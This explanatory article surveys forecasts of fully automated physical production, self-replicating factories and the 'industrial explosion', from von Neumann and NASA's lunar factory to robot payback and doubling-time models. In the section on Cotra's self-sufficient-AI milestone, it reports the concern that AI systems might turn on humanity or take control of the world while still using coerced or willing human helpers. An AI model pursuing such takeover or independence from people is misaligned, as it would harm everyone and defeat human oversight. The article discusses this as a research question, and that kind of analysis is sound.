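# Forecasts of Fully Automated Physical Production and Self-Replicating Factories

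## What would physical production without people mean?

Fully automated physical production means making goods, and the machines that make them, without human labour. No economy works this way today. Mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the mid-twentieth century, mostly as machines that build copies of themselves. Interest has grown again because AI systems do a rising share of cognitive work. If they could also direct robots well enough to replace manual workers, factories could in principle build more factories without waiting for more people, and physical output could grow much faster than it does now. How far off that is depends on which production work people still do. Chip production is useful to examine because AI cannot expand without more chips.

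### The human work behind an AI chip

AI chips reach their users in racks, cabinets that hold many processors together with their memory, cables and cooling. Vera Rubin, the chip company NVIDIA's current system, entered full production around the end of May 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), hundreds of companies work on it in more than 350 factories across 30 countries, and 150 of those companies are in Taiwan. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said each system has almost two million parts (GamesBeat, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang arrives in Taiwan ahead of GTC Taipei*, 2026).

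In *Self-sufficient AI*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) asked what AI systems would have to take over to survive and grow without humans. Her list starts with mines for high-purity quartz and plants that turn the quartz into silicon wafers. Next come the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light and help turn the wafers into chips, followed by the buildings that house the chips and the power stations that run them. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, describes some of the human work involved. Lee noted that thousands of people in Taiwan's chip plants hold very specific knowledge, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a certain fault. Someone also has to be there on the night shift when a machine breaks.

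A finished piece of silicon must go through several more stages before it becomes a usable processor. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) lists substrates (the small boards that connect a chip to everything else), advanced packaging (which joins chips and memory into one unit), testing, and the optical engines that turn electrical signals into light. Each stage has its own specialist suppliers, and NVIDIA has signed billion-dollar deals with six of them for capacity in 2027 and 2028.

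A factory with a hundred automated lines can still have a workforce. Amphenol makes a cable cartridge for NVIDIA in Vietnam and built over a hundred automated lines to do it. The cartridge has 1,500 small cable legs and a target of less than one defect per million parts. In NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), Deb Shoquist, NVIDIA's head of operations, gave much of the credit to know-how and dedication. She described the staff who run her suppliers' production floors as "the people that really know the problems of manufacturing". They ask her for quality engineers and technical support, and sometimes for more automation. This is a company interview praising its partners, so it is weak evidence on how many workers such a plant needs.

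The labour needed for production can also fall without new robots. Huang said that the assembly time for one rack had dropped from two hours to five minutes, and Bruyas (2026) attributed the drop to a redesign around a central circuit board.

The rack then goes to a data centre that construction crews built and electricians wired. Other workers build and run the power plants, and technicians replace equipment that fails. Lee's examples of upkeep are climbing a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable and moving through a crawl space to connect one.

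The term *hardware layer* means the physical base of AI: chips, data centres and power supply, and the mines, plants and machines that produce and repair them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls nearly the same things "AI production". The layer's boundary is unclear. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, because somebody must also mine the ores and move the goods. The boundary also depends on how many people work in the layer, because workers need farms, houses and schools that a layer without workers could drop.

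### Four degrees of automation

People use the phrase "fully automated" for at least four different things.

The most modest meaning is a **factory floor with the lights off**. Machines run for a shift with nobody beside them, so the owner can save on lighting. People still plan the work, load materials and fix breakdowns, from another room or on the next shift. An early example is the factory that the Japanese firm FANUC announced in 1980, where robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that this "unmanned" plant would still open with 100 supervisory staff and grow to 200 within five years. Those 200 would be less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output.

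A **plant without operators** has nobody, on site or remote, who runs, adjusts or repairs the machines. In a 1970s government study of unmanned manufacturing, which Freitas and Zachary also described, Japanese planners envisioned a plant with a crew of 10 instead of about 750. The plan would have removed almost 99 percent of the jobs, but the plant would still have needed people to run.

A **supply chain without workers** extends the same condition to every plant, mine, port and power station that feeds the final product. For Vera Rubin, that means the 350 factories and everything upstream of them. Such a chain could turn out chips for years with no human labour, but it would rely on machines that people had built and installed, and output would fall as those machines wore out.

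A **system that also copies itself** makes its own replacements and additions, including machine tools, buildings and power plants. Freitas and Zachary distinguished production, in which a machine turns inputs into useful output and stays unchanged, from replication, in which it makes a complete physical copy of itself. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, illustrates the difference. Ore, coal and rubber came from Ford's own mines and plantations, and the site made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, considered it nearly self-contained in making cars. But workers ran it throughout, and it made cars, tractors and naval vessels rather than copies of itself.

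An industrial economy can copy itself with people still working in it. The factories of the United States, taken together, can make more factories, which is how the existing ones were built. Freitas and Merkle therefore call such an economy self-replicating whether humans or machines control it. This copying is slow today, and the forecasts of very fast growth concern an economy that could copy itself without people.

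### Closure

A *self-replicating factory* is a productive system that can make a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. The system may be a whole network of plants. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in its note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that a single robot probably could not build another one alone, but that a set of factories might, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

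*Closure* measures how near a system comes to this. It is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that the system can supply itself. A system with full closure imports nothing. Information is included because a factory that needs instructions from outside is as dependent as one that needs steel.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA-sponsored study of a self-copying factory on the Moon, broke closure down into eleven questions. Can the system assemble all its machines and all their subassemblies? Can it shape every part, extract every material and mine every mineral? Can it transport, check and store all of these? Can it repair, control and power every subsystem? The designer then has to ask whether the system can do each of these things in sufficient quantity and fast enough. If any answer is no, the designer has to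 add a machine, whose own parts may open further gaps, and ask the questions again.

The last few percent of closure require the most raw material. The NASA team calculated that a factory could reach more than 90 percent closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of new factory. Full closure would take 45 kilograms of soil for a simple design that used 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a design with the material mix of American industry, which used 84 elements. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and ship in the rest, which engineers call "vitamins" after the substances that a body needs but cannot make.

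At 96 percent closure by weight, each imported kilogram supports 25 kilograms of new equipment. The system still depends on imports, though. To grow tenfold, it needs ten times the vitamins, the items it cannot make itself, so over time it can grow no faster than their supply.

An engineer quoted by Freitas and Merkle said that microchips top everyone's list of "vitamins", the parts a self-replicating factory imports instead of making, because it takes tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chip it makes. Designers of a lunar factory can avoid this problem by importing chips, but designers of a self-contained AI industry cannot, because the industry's purpose is to produce them.

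### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *g* per year is *e*^(*gt*) times its starting size after *t* years. It doubles when *e*^(*gt*) equals 2, after 0.693/*g* years. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year (*g* = 0.03) therefore doubles in about 23 years, while one with *g* = 0.7 doubles in about one year. Over a decade, the slower economy becomes about a third larger and the faster one grows to roughly 1,100 times its starting size. A rate of 0.7 produces more than a 70 percent rise over a year because the additions made during the year also grow.

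An *industrial explosion* is growth in physical output that accelerates once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. The name comes from Forethought, by analogy with the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems. Growth accelerates because the technology improves as robots and factories multiply, which shortens the time they take to double in number. If the technology didn't change, their number would double at regular intervals.

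Most calculations of how fast automated production could expand assume *full automation*, meaning that machines can do every cognitive and physical task that production needs. This is a much stronger assumption than automating nearly everything. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee expected companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire a person to do the rest, and then scale up this arrangement. Output per worker would rise enormously, but total output would still depend on finding workers.

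### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning a set of AI systems, along with the chips, industry and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on, and build more of it. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from events such as geomagnetic storms. In the terms above, this is full closure of the hardware layer, including its control. Machines would not have to take over the parts of the economy that serve only human consumers.

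To meet the definition, AI systems must be deployed as well as capable. They might be able to run every power station through robots while people still did the work, and if those people died, the grid might fail before the machines could take over. Cotra considers the deployment requirement an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

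Cotra is interested in the milestone because AI systems might turn on humanity. Systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also end their own existence. She does not consider the period before self-sufficiency safe, because AI could conceivably take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work.

That is one reason Cotra proposed weaker versions of the milestone in the debate. These depend on how many people a given population of AI systems still needs and how skilled those people must be. An AI that could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces would depend less on human skill than one that needs trained chip engineers. The number of people matters too, because if AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds, coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, but nobody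 has counted them. She has called for a detailed map of the whole chain so that researchers could track the number as it falls.

Lee agreed that AI-directed human labour could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he doubted that a few thousand people would ever be enough, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world. If production needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and a worker in Taiwan can't help.

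Cotra later added a more distant milestone, AI production supremacy, the point at which removing all humans from the hardware layer would raise its output.

### How fast, and when

One dispute is over how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on American industry that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, according to *AI industrial takeoff*, a series of posts that tries to calculate the maximum growth rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that growth may be held back by "weak links", tasks that stay scarce and limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

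The other dispute is about timing, on which forecasters differ by decades. Resolving one dispute would not resolve the other. An estimate of annual doubling describes an economy in which machines already do everything, so a reader can accept the arithmetic and still expect such machines to arrive very late. Someone who expects capable robots soon can also think that construction, energy or human tasks that are hard to automate would keep growth much slower.

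## Has anyone designed or built a machine that copies itself?

Mathematicians have proved that a machine can copy itself. Engineers have built robots that assemble duplicates from ready-made modules, and a printer that makes some of its own parts. Nobody has built a machine that turns raw materials into a complete copy of itself.

### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine would have to be organised to reproduce. (The von Neumann growth rate, a measure of how fast an economy can expand, is a separate idea of his.) Self-reproduction seemed impossible for two reasons. First, machines appeared able to make only things simpler than themselves. Freitas and Merkle record von Neumann's remark that a tool which stamps out parts is necessarily more complicated than the parts. Second, a self-copying machine would need a description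 of itself. If that description is part of the machine, the machine seems to need a description of the description too, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution was to use one description twice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the scheme with three machines. The constructor, A, builds whatever a description specifies. The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it, and the controller, C, runs the other two in order. The description covers A, B and C but not itself. Reproduction then takes three steps:

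1. C makes B produce two copies of the description.
2. C makes A follow one of the copies, which it uses up, and build a new A, B and C from loose parts.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The parent still has its original description and the offspring has its own, so both can repeat the process. The regress disappears because B treats the description as a string of symbols, which never has to contain itself. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that without the copying step, a constructor that receives its own description can build another constructor, but the offspring has no description and cannot continue the line. *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), the lunar-factory chapter of NASA's 1980 study, compares the scheme to a living cell, which reads its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA for its offspring.

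Von Neumann described this machine in two settings. In the first, which he treated only informally, the machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against its instructions, and either joins it to the growing copy or throws it back. The second is a grid of squares, an idea he took from the mathematician Stan Ulam. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern on this grid that could build any pattern of inactive squares, including an inactive copy of itself, which it then switched on.

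This proved that self-copying involves no contradiction and that a machine can make another as complex as itself. But it left out most of what a factory does. In the sea of parts, the components are already made, and Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, note that von Neumann ignored fuel and energy. On the grid, building means changing the states of squares, so there is no ore to refine or part to cut to size. A single wrong signal can also ruin the result.

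A replicator is less impressive if the parts it is given are already mostly assembled. For example, the NASA team imagined a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team took on the materials and energy that von Neumann had set aside. Its design starts with a 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload that four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. The seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig soil at the rim and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate it into metals, minerals and other materials. Other machines would cast these into parts, finish them with lasers and assemble them into new equipment. NASA estimated the masses as follows:

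| Subsystem | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Paving robots, which lay the factory floor | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Warehouse, transport vehicles and positioning beacons | 3 |
| Main computer | 2.2 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| **Total** | **63–146** |

The factory would need about 1.7 megawatts of power and would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy. The team chose the one-year replication time and the 100 tons as working values, then checked that rough estimates for the subsystems were consistent with them. The estimates list a three-ton electronics plant in brackets, but the lower total is too small to include it. The team called the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

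Its growth forecasts depend heavily on whether existing factories work together to build each new one. The team's headline figure assumes they do, so new machines start contributing sooner and the total grows by a factor of 2.7 a year. After 18 working years, the factories would produce about 4 billion tons a year, roughly the whole world's industrial output when the team was writing. If each factory builds its own copy instead, the number doubles every year after the first, and output at the same date is 13 million tons a year, almost 300 times less. Lack of room could also slow growth, because a factory surrounded by its own copies has no free edge to build on unless the machines keep routes open for materials.

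The factory would import "vitamins", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments that weigh little but are hard to make. Earlier studies that the team cited put such imports at 4 to 10 percent, but for space plants that did not copy themselves. A smaller design in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) also relied on imports. Its 37-ton installation would copy itself in 90 days by making 33 tons of equipment and receiving about four tons of specialised or labour-intensive components from Earth.

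The NASA team also considered having workers on Earth operate the factory remotely, or having people live in it and help it reproduce.

### What engineers have built

The working replicators fall far short of these designs, and most only assemble ready-made parts. In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose made wooden blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting piece when someone shook them. Jones and colleagues report that in 2003 Suthakorn's group built a robot that assembled a replica from ready-made subsystems in 135 seconds, using three assembly stations.

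The best-known example came from the roboticist Hod Lipson's group. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) presented robots made of cubes that swivel along a diagonal. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a tower of four cubes copied itself in two and a half minutes, with help from the unfinished copy. The tower copied only the arrangement of the cubes. Each cube already held a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, as Weiss reported in Science News, and researchers placed new cubes within the robot's reach. Plates in the floor supplied the power.

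Lipson's group returned to the problem in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), using prebuilt modules that each contained two motors, a battery and a microcontroller. A parent robot made of three or five modules used magnets to collect an equal number of spares scattered around the workspace. The spares folded into a second robot, which then broke away. The robots no longer needed powered floor plates, but they were less autonomous than the cubes because a person steered the parent to each spare and judged by eye whether it had attached. The team reported one success for each of the two body shapes and has not tested whether an offspring can make another robot.

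RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at Bath University, makes parts from layers of melted plastic, but people have to assemble them. In May 2008 a RepRap finished printing the plastic parts for a second machine, which worked as well as the first and printed one of its own belt tensioners. Jones and colleagues count 48 percent of the machine's parts as self-made, or 13 percent when nuts, bolts and washers are included. People also supplied the motors, electronics and steel rods, and adjusted the machine with measuring tools that it could not make.

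Bowyer planned for RepRap's owners to help it reproduce. He compared them to bees that help a flower reproduce in return for nectar, and the household goods they print to the nectar. By 2010 there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related printers, though nobody knows how many of them came from another RepRap. According to the RepRap project's website, future versions will print their own circuitry, but not their chips.

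### Feynman's machine shop

A machine shop could copy more of itself than a plastic printer can, because lathes and milling machines cut steel and are mostly made of steel. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, by the engineer Carl Feynman (2024), proposes a small shop in which AI and robot arms replace the machinist. The "Autofac" would be a metal shed one metre across, weighing about 50 kilograms. It would hold a two-armed robot, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven, and attachments for winding motors and making ball bearings. People would put in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and about a month later they would have a second Autofac and a can of scrap.

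Feynman based the timing on an ordinary machine shop. He took the price of its machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. This gave about a year of work for one machinist to reproduce the shop, and a professional machinist he consulted agreed. He then adjusted the figure:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

The factor of one fifth accounts for building everything at a fifth of the normal size, the factor of one quarter for working around the clock, and the factor of two for robots being clumsier than people. A full-size robot shop would therefore take about six months, and shrinking it reduces that to five weeks.

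Smaller machines can copy themselves faster because the amount of metal in their parts shrinks more than their cutting rate does. If a cutting tool moves at its usual speed but makes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, it removes metal at 1/25 of the usual rate. The parts contain only 1/125 as much metal, so the job takes a fifth of the time. Faster copying soon makes up for the small size. By Feynman's figures, one Autofac would grow into 50,000 tons of machinery in two years, while a full-size robot shop that started at 6.25 tons would reach 100 tons.

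Some processes do not follow this rule. Feynman acknowledged that ovens and electric motors take up relatively more room as everything else shrinks. Steelmaking barely scales down, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. He guessed that the smallest sensible batch is about a cubic metre, enough for 100 Autofacs. Wind turbines work much better when they are large, so he proposed one giant turbine for a group of Autofacs. The five weeks therefore cover machining and assembly, while large equipment has to supply the steel and power.

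Imports are a more serious limit. Feynman estimated that an Autofac is 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and 2 percent everything else, including wire, electronics and furnace clay. He called that last 2 percent, about a kilogram, the "starter pack". He imagined a colony on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, that would make its own steel and electricity and reach a billion Autofacs in three years. The colony would need a billion starter packs, and because it would double every five weeks, half of them, about 500,000 tons, would have to arrive in the last five weeks. The factories that make the packs would have to expand as fast as the colony, and Feynman's estimate does not cover them. One reader objected that weight is a poor measure of effort, since the light parts take far more work per kilogram than the steel.

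The AI would also ask people for help with problems it could not solve. If the number of Autofacs doubles every five weeks, the help each one needs must fall just as quickly, or the colony will run out of helpers. Feynman hoped the need for help would fall this fast as the software learned from each answer, but he could not show that it would.

Another reader asked whether each generation would be less precise than the one before. Feynman answered that between 1750 and 1840 toolmakers had worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones, partly by grinding surfaces with abrasive powder. He added the powder to his list of imports after this exchange.

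### Why the last few percent are hard

Adding a machine to close one gap can create others, and the NASA team stated when the list of additions stops growing. Let *m* be the average number of new parts that a designer must add to the factory to make each part already in it. Those new parts require further additions, so the full list is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … times as long as the original. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. If *m* is 0.5, the list doubles in length, and if *m* is 0.99, the list becomes a hundred times as long.

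Ordinary steel parts require little extra equipment, since one lathe can make thousands of different shafts and screws. Chips, bearings and precision tools require much more because they need equipment that makes little else. In the discussion of Feynman's proposal, an engineer with experience of automated machining noted that drawing wire requires a die that a mill and lathe cannot easily produce, that furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and that circuit boards and plastics need a chemical industry.

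A whole economy doesn't have this problem, because it contains the wire-die makers, the chemical plants and the chip plants, along with people who assemble, adjust and repair the machines. Without those people, machines would have to do all the work that people do now. The NASA team did not know how small an economy of machines could be and still supply itself.

Feynman proposes simplifying the economy until a small machine can copy most of it, and importing the rest. The discussion of his proposal also raised the opposite approach of building a humanoid robot that can work in existing factories, then using it to replace the workers who make the robot.

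## Why might robots that build robots cause explosive growth?

If robots could replace the workers in existing factories, the economy could make its own labour as well as its own machines. The argument that this would cause an industrial explosion runs as follows:

1. Factories can make machines but not workers, so extra machines soon lack operators. This is an empirical claim about today's economy.
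2. Robots under AI control will be able to do all the work that physical production needs. This is an empirical prediction and the least certain premise.
3. These robots will cost little compared with the work they do. This is also empirical, and current prices offer some evidence.
4. Their owners will use much of the output to build more robots and plants. This is an empirical prediction about how firms and governments behave.
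5. Output will therefore compound. This step is arithmetic, as long as nothing else that production needs stays in fixed supply.

### Why workers limit growth today

In a simple textbook model, machines account for a third of output and labour for the rest. Doubling only the machines raises output by just 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)), while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. Building far more factories than people can staff is therefore a poor investment. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

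Once robots do the work, machines supply the labour. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, *K*, which economists write as *A* × *K*, where *A* is the yearly output per dollar of machinery. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. Suppose each dollar of machinery yields 60 cents of output a year and a tenth of the machines wears out. If owners reinvest everything, growth is 50 percent a year, compounded continuously, and the economy doubles in about 17 months. If they reinvest a fifth, growth is 2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the fourth premise matters as much as the robots.

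The economist Robin Hanson gave an early formal version of the argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, the world economy doubles every 16 years while computers are expensive and only assist workers. When computers become cheap enough to replace workers, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year and the doubling time falls to 18 months. This requires computer prices to halve every two years. With constant prices, his formula gives growth of about 4 percent even after machines replace workers, because he assumed that doubling every input multiplies output by only about 1.7. Binder does not need falling prices because he assumes that doubling the number of mines, plants and robots doubles output.

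Hanson later gave a simpler version of the argument in a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He wrote that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months while the workforce grows slowly, so substitutes for almost all workers might let the economy double every month or so. He offered no data on how fast factories can double capital, and Binder estimates a much longer doubling time of one year. The independent researcher Carl Shulman made a similar case in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He thought doubling times could fall to a few months or less, assuming large improvements in technology.

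In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) found that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if machines did no research.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because such jobs already demand real-time control and spatial reasoning. He adds that the hardware is good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks. But he notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so these cases do not show that robots would be fast or cheap. Someone who reposted the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication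 of how likely it is.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Binder supports the third premise with a calculation. A robot that runs around the clock works 8,760 hours a year. If it replaces labour at $30 an hour, its work is worth about $263,000 a year. A $30,000 robot therefore pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The price is a forecast. In his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder put current humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. The table shows how the result changes with a higher price or a slower robot. The last column is what the robot earns beyond its price if it wears out after a year.

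| Price | Speed | Payback time | Surplus after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Human | 6 weeks | $233,000 |
| $30,000 | Half human | 12 weeks | $101,000 |
| $100,000 | Human | 20 weeks | $163,000 |
| $100,000 | Half human | 40 weeks | $31,000 |

A one-year life doesn't change the payback time, but it leaves less of the robot's earnings for expansion. In the last row, about three-quarters of the robot's earnings go on replacing it. If the same slow, expensive robot ran for only 2,000 hours a year, like a human employee, it would need more than three years to pay for itself and would wear out long before then.

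The six-week figure also leaves out the cost of the chips that control the robot. Binder estimates that a server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and assumes that it has the computing power of 30 human brains and so could run 30 robots. This adds about $14,000 to the cost of each robot and lengthens the payback time to nine weeks. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, its share of the servers would cost $1.4 million and the payback time would exceed five years. However, he expects specialised AI to need less computing than a brain.

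### From payback time to doubling time

The number of robots may take longer to double than a single robot takes to pay for itself. In a Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider a $100,000 robot whose work is worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots in one year would mean paying for new factories within that year, at ten times the usual annual charge. Factories also take one to two years to build.

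These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would take over the paid design and management work included in a robot's price.

The payback calculation also uses today's wages. As robots multiplied, competition among them would lower the price of an hour's work, so later robots would earn less than earlier ones. They could still build just as much, so estimates based on physical production are more informative than estimates based on wages.

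Davidson and Hadshar prefer an estimate based on what manufacturers own and produce. In 2022, American manufacturers held buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they added that year. If they had put all of that added value into new buildings and equipment, their stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the note they suggest that the first doublings might take a few years. The input-output tables that Binder uses are more detailed because they also cover the industries that supply manufacturers.

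### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise well before robots can replace every worker. In their first stage, *AI-directed human labour*, AI systems watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise them as they work, and reorganise the firms that employ them. They estimate that this could multiply physical output by about ten within a few years. The estimate combines three factors:

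- AI advice brings ordinary workers up to the level of the best, which doubles output. Studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- AI planning brings ordinary firms up to the level of the top ones, which triples output.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into manual work, which doubles the manual workforce and, by their reckoning, output.

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. The last factor is doubtful because, in the textbook model above, doubling the workers without adding machines raises output only about 1.6 times. One reader of the note also pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there may not be enough recruits. Another reader thought the estimate might be too low, because the best workers may outperform the average by more than Davidson and Hadshar assumed.

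Human efficiency has a limit, so further growth would require robots. In the second stage, *fully autonomous robot factories*, robots and other machines do every physical task, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for this stage. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

The third stage is *nanotechnology*, in which machines built at the scale of atoms make larger objects and copies of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could then fall to weeks or days. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call this stage "atomically precise manufacturing" and discuss the case for weekly doubling in the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*

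Davidson and Hadshar expect this to begin after an intelligence explosion has started. They argue that cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work because AI developers have more data on it and can test systems without dealing with the physical world. AI research in particular involves a narrower range of tasks than industry does.

They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robots would take one to four years to double in number. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

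Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to come first, but Hanson argues that if it needs machines at least as smart as people, those machines would first transform growth by working in factories. That would be true only if factories could adopt AI faster than AI could improve itself, and building robots takes time. Davidson and Hadshar's order therefore seems more likely, although workers directed by AI could raise output while robots were still scarce.

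### Learning by doing

Manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more, and cheaper robots can multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate.

They collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies, and about 3 for the whole economy. They judge from these that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

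The rate of learning makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling of the robot stock takes a year and the stock has to double nine times, which multiplies it by 512. Without learning, this takes nine years. If learning doubles the growth rate after every five doublings of the stock, it takes seven years. The time falls to a little over five years if the growth rate doubles after every three, and to just under two if it doubles after every one.

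The evidence for this acceleration is weaker than that for the starting speed. No good cost data exist for robots, and the figure for the whole economy comes from a study that counted research spending rather than units produced. Lower costs also do not always mean faster construction. Robots could become cheap while the power stations or chip plants they depend on still took years to build, and whichever took longest would limit growth.

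Davidson and Hadshar extrapolated the learning rates to 100 trillion robots, the number they think Earth's solar energy could support. The cautious version gave a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours and the fastest less than a second. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so the learning rates must stop applying at some point before then.

Hanson's model is just as sensitive to small errors in its assumptions. When he let technology improve with experience, reducing the share of output that depended on human labour from 25 to 24.1 percent cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth accelerated without limit.

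### Could machines multiply as fast as insects?

The case for the nanotechnology stage relies partly on biology, where small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a pair of fruit flies in ideal conditions could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about once a day. A rat population can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains because bacteria, which double in hours, may be too simple to build an industrial economy, though they concede that fruit flies cannot follow instructions either.

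In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host asked whether a complex machine economy would reproduce slowly, as large animals do. Shulman replied that large animals reproduce slowly partly because they must search for food and learn for years. Farmers have bred chickens that grow enormous in six weeks when food is plentiful, and trained AI systems can be copied without training each copy.

But chickens and fruit flies eat organic matter that other organisms have already made, whereas a factory has to extract metals and silicon from rock. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note estimated that turning existing organic matter into new tissue takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, while making industrial equipment from minerals takes about 100. Dividing this energy by the power that each kilogram of machinery can use gives the time the machinery needs to produce its own weight. At 1 to 10 watts per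 kilogram, that time is one to twelve days for organic matter and four months to three years for minerals.

Duckweed is a partial counterexample, because it makes its own food from sunlight and can still double in one and a half to five days. But it takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, so it does not have to smelt anything either. A smaller machine would still need energy to break down rock. Tiny machines would also lose much of their advantage when packed together, because heat could escape only through the outside of the pile.

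Machines made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen might avoid smelting, as living things do. Evolution has probably not found the fastest possible design, so organisms do not set a firm limit on how quickly such machines could replicate. Duckweed shows that simple living material can double within days, but this is weak evidence that a system able to make chips and power stations could do the same. The estimate of annual doubling does not rely on such nanotechnology.

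### Who would buy so much?

Firms normally expand when they expect to sell more. If robots replaced most workers, wages would make up a smaller share of income, as Trammell and Korinek also find, and workers could not be the main customers. This raises the question of who would buy twice as many goods every year.

Robots that build robots might cause explosive growth partly because people want far more than they have. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Shulman expects richer people to spend more on housing, medicine and safety. But people need income to buy these things, so this demand depends on who owns the robots and how much governments redistribute. Explosive growth would also soon satisfy this demand, because output that doubles every year grows tenfold in less than three and a half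 years.

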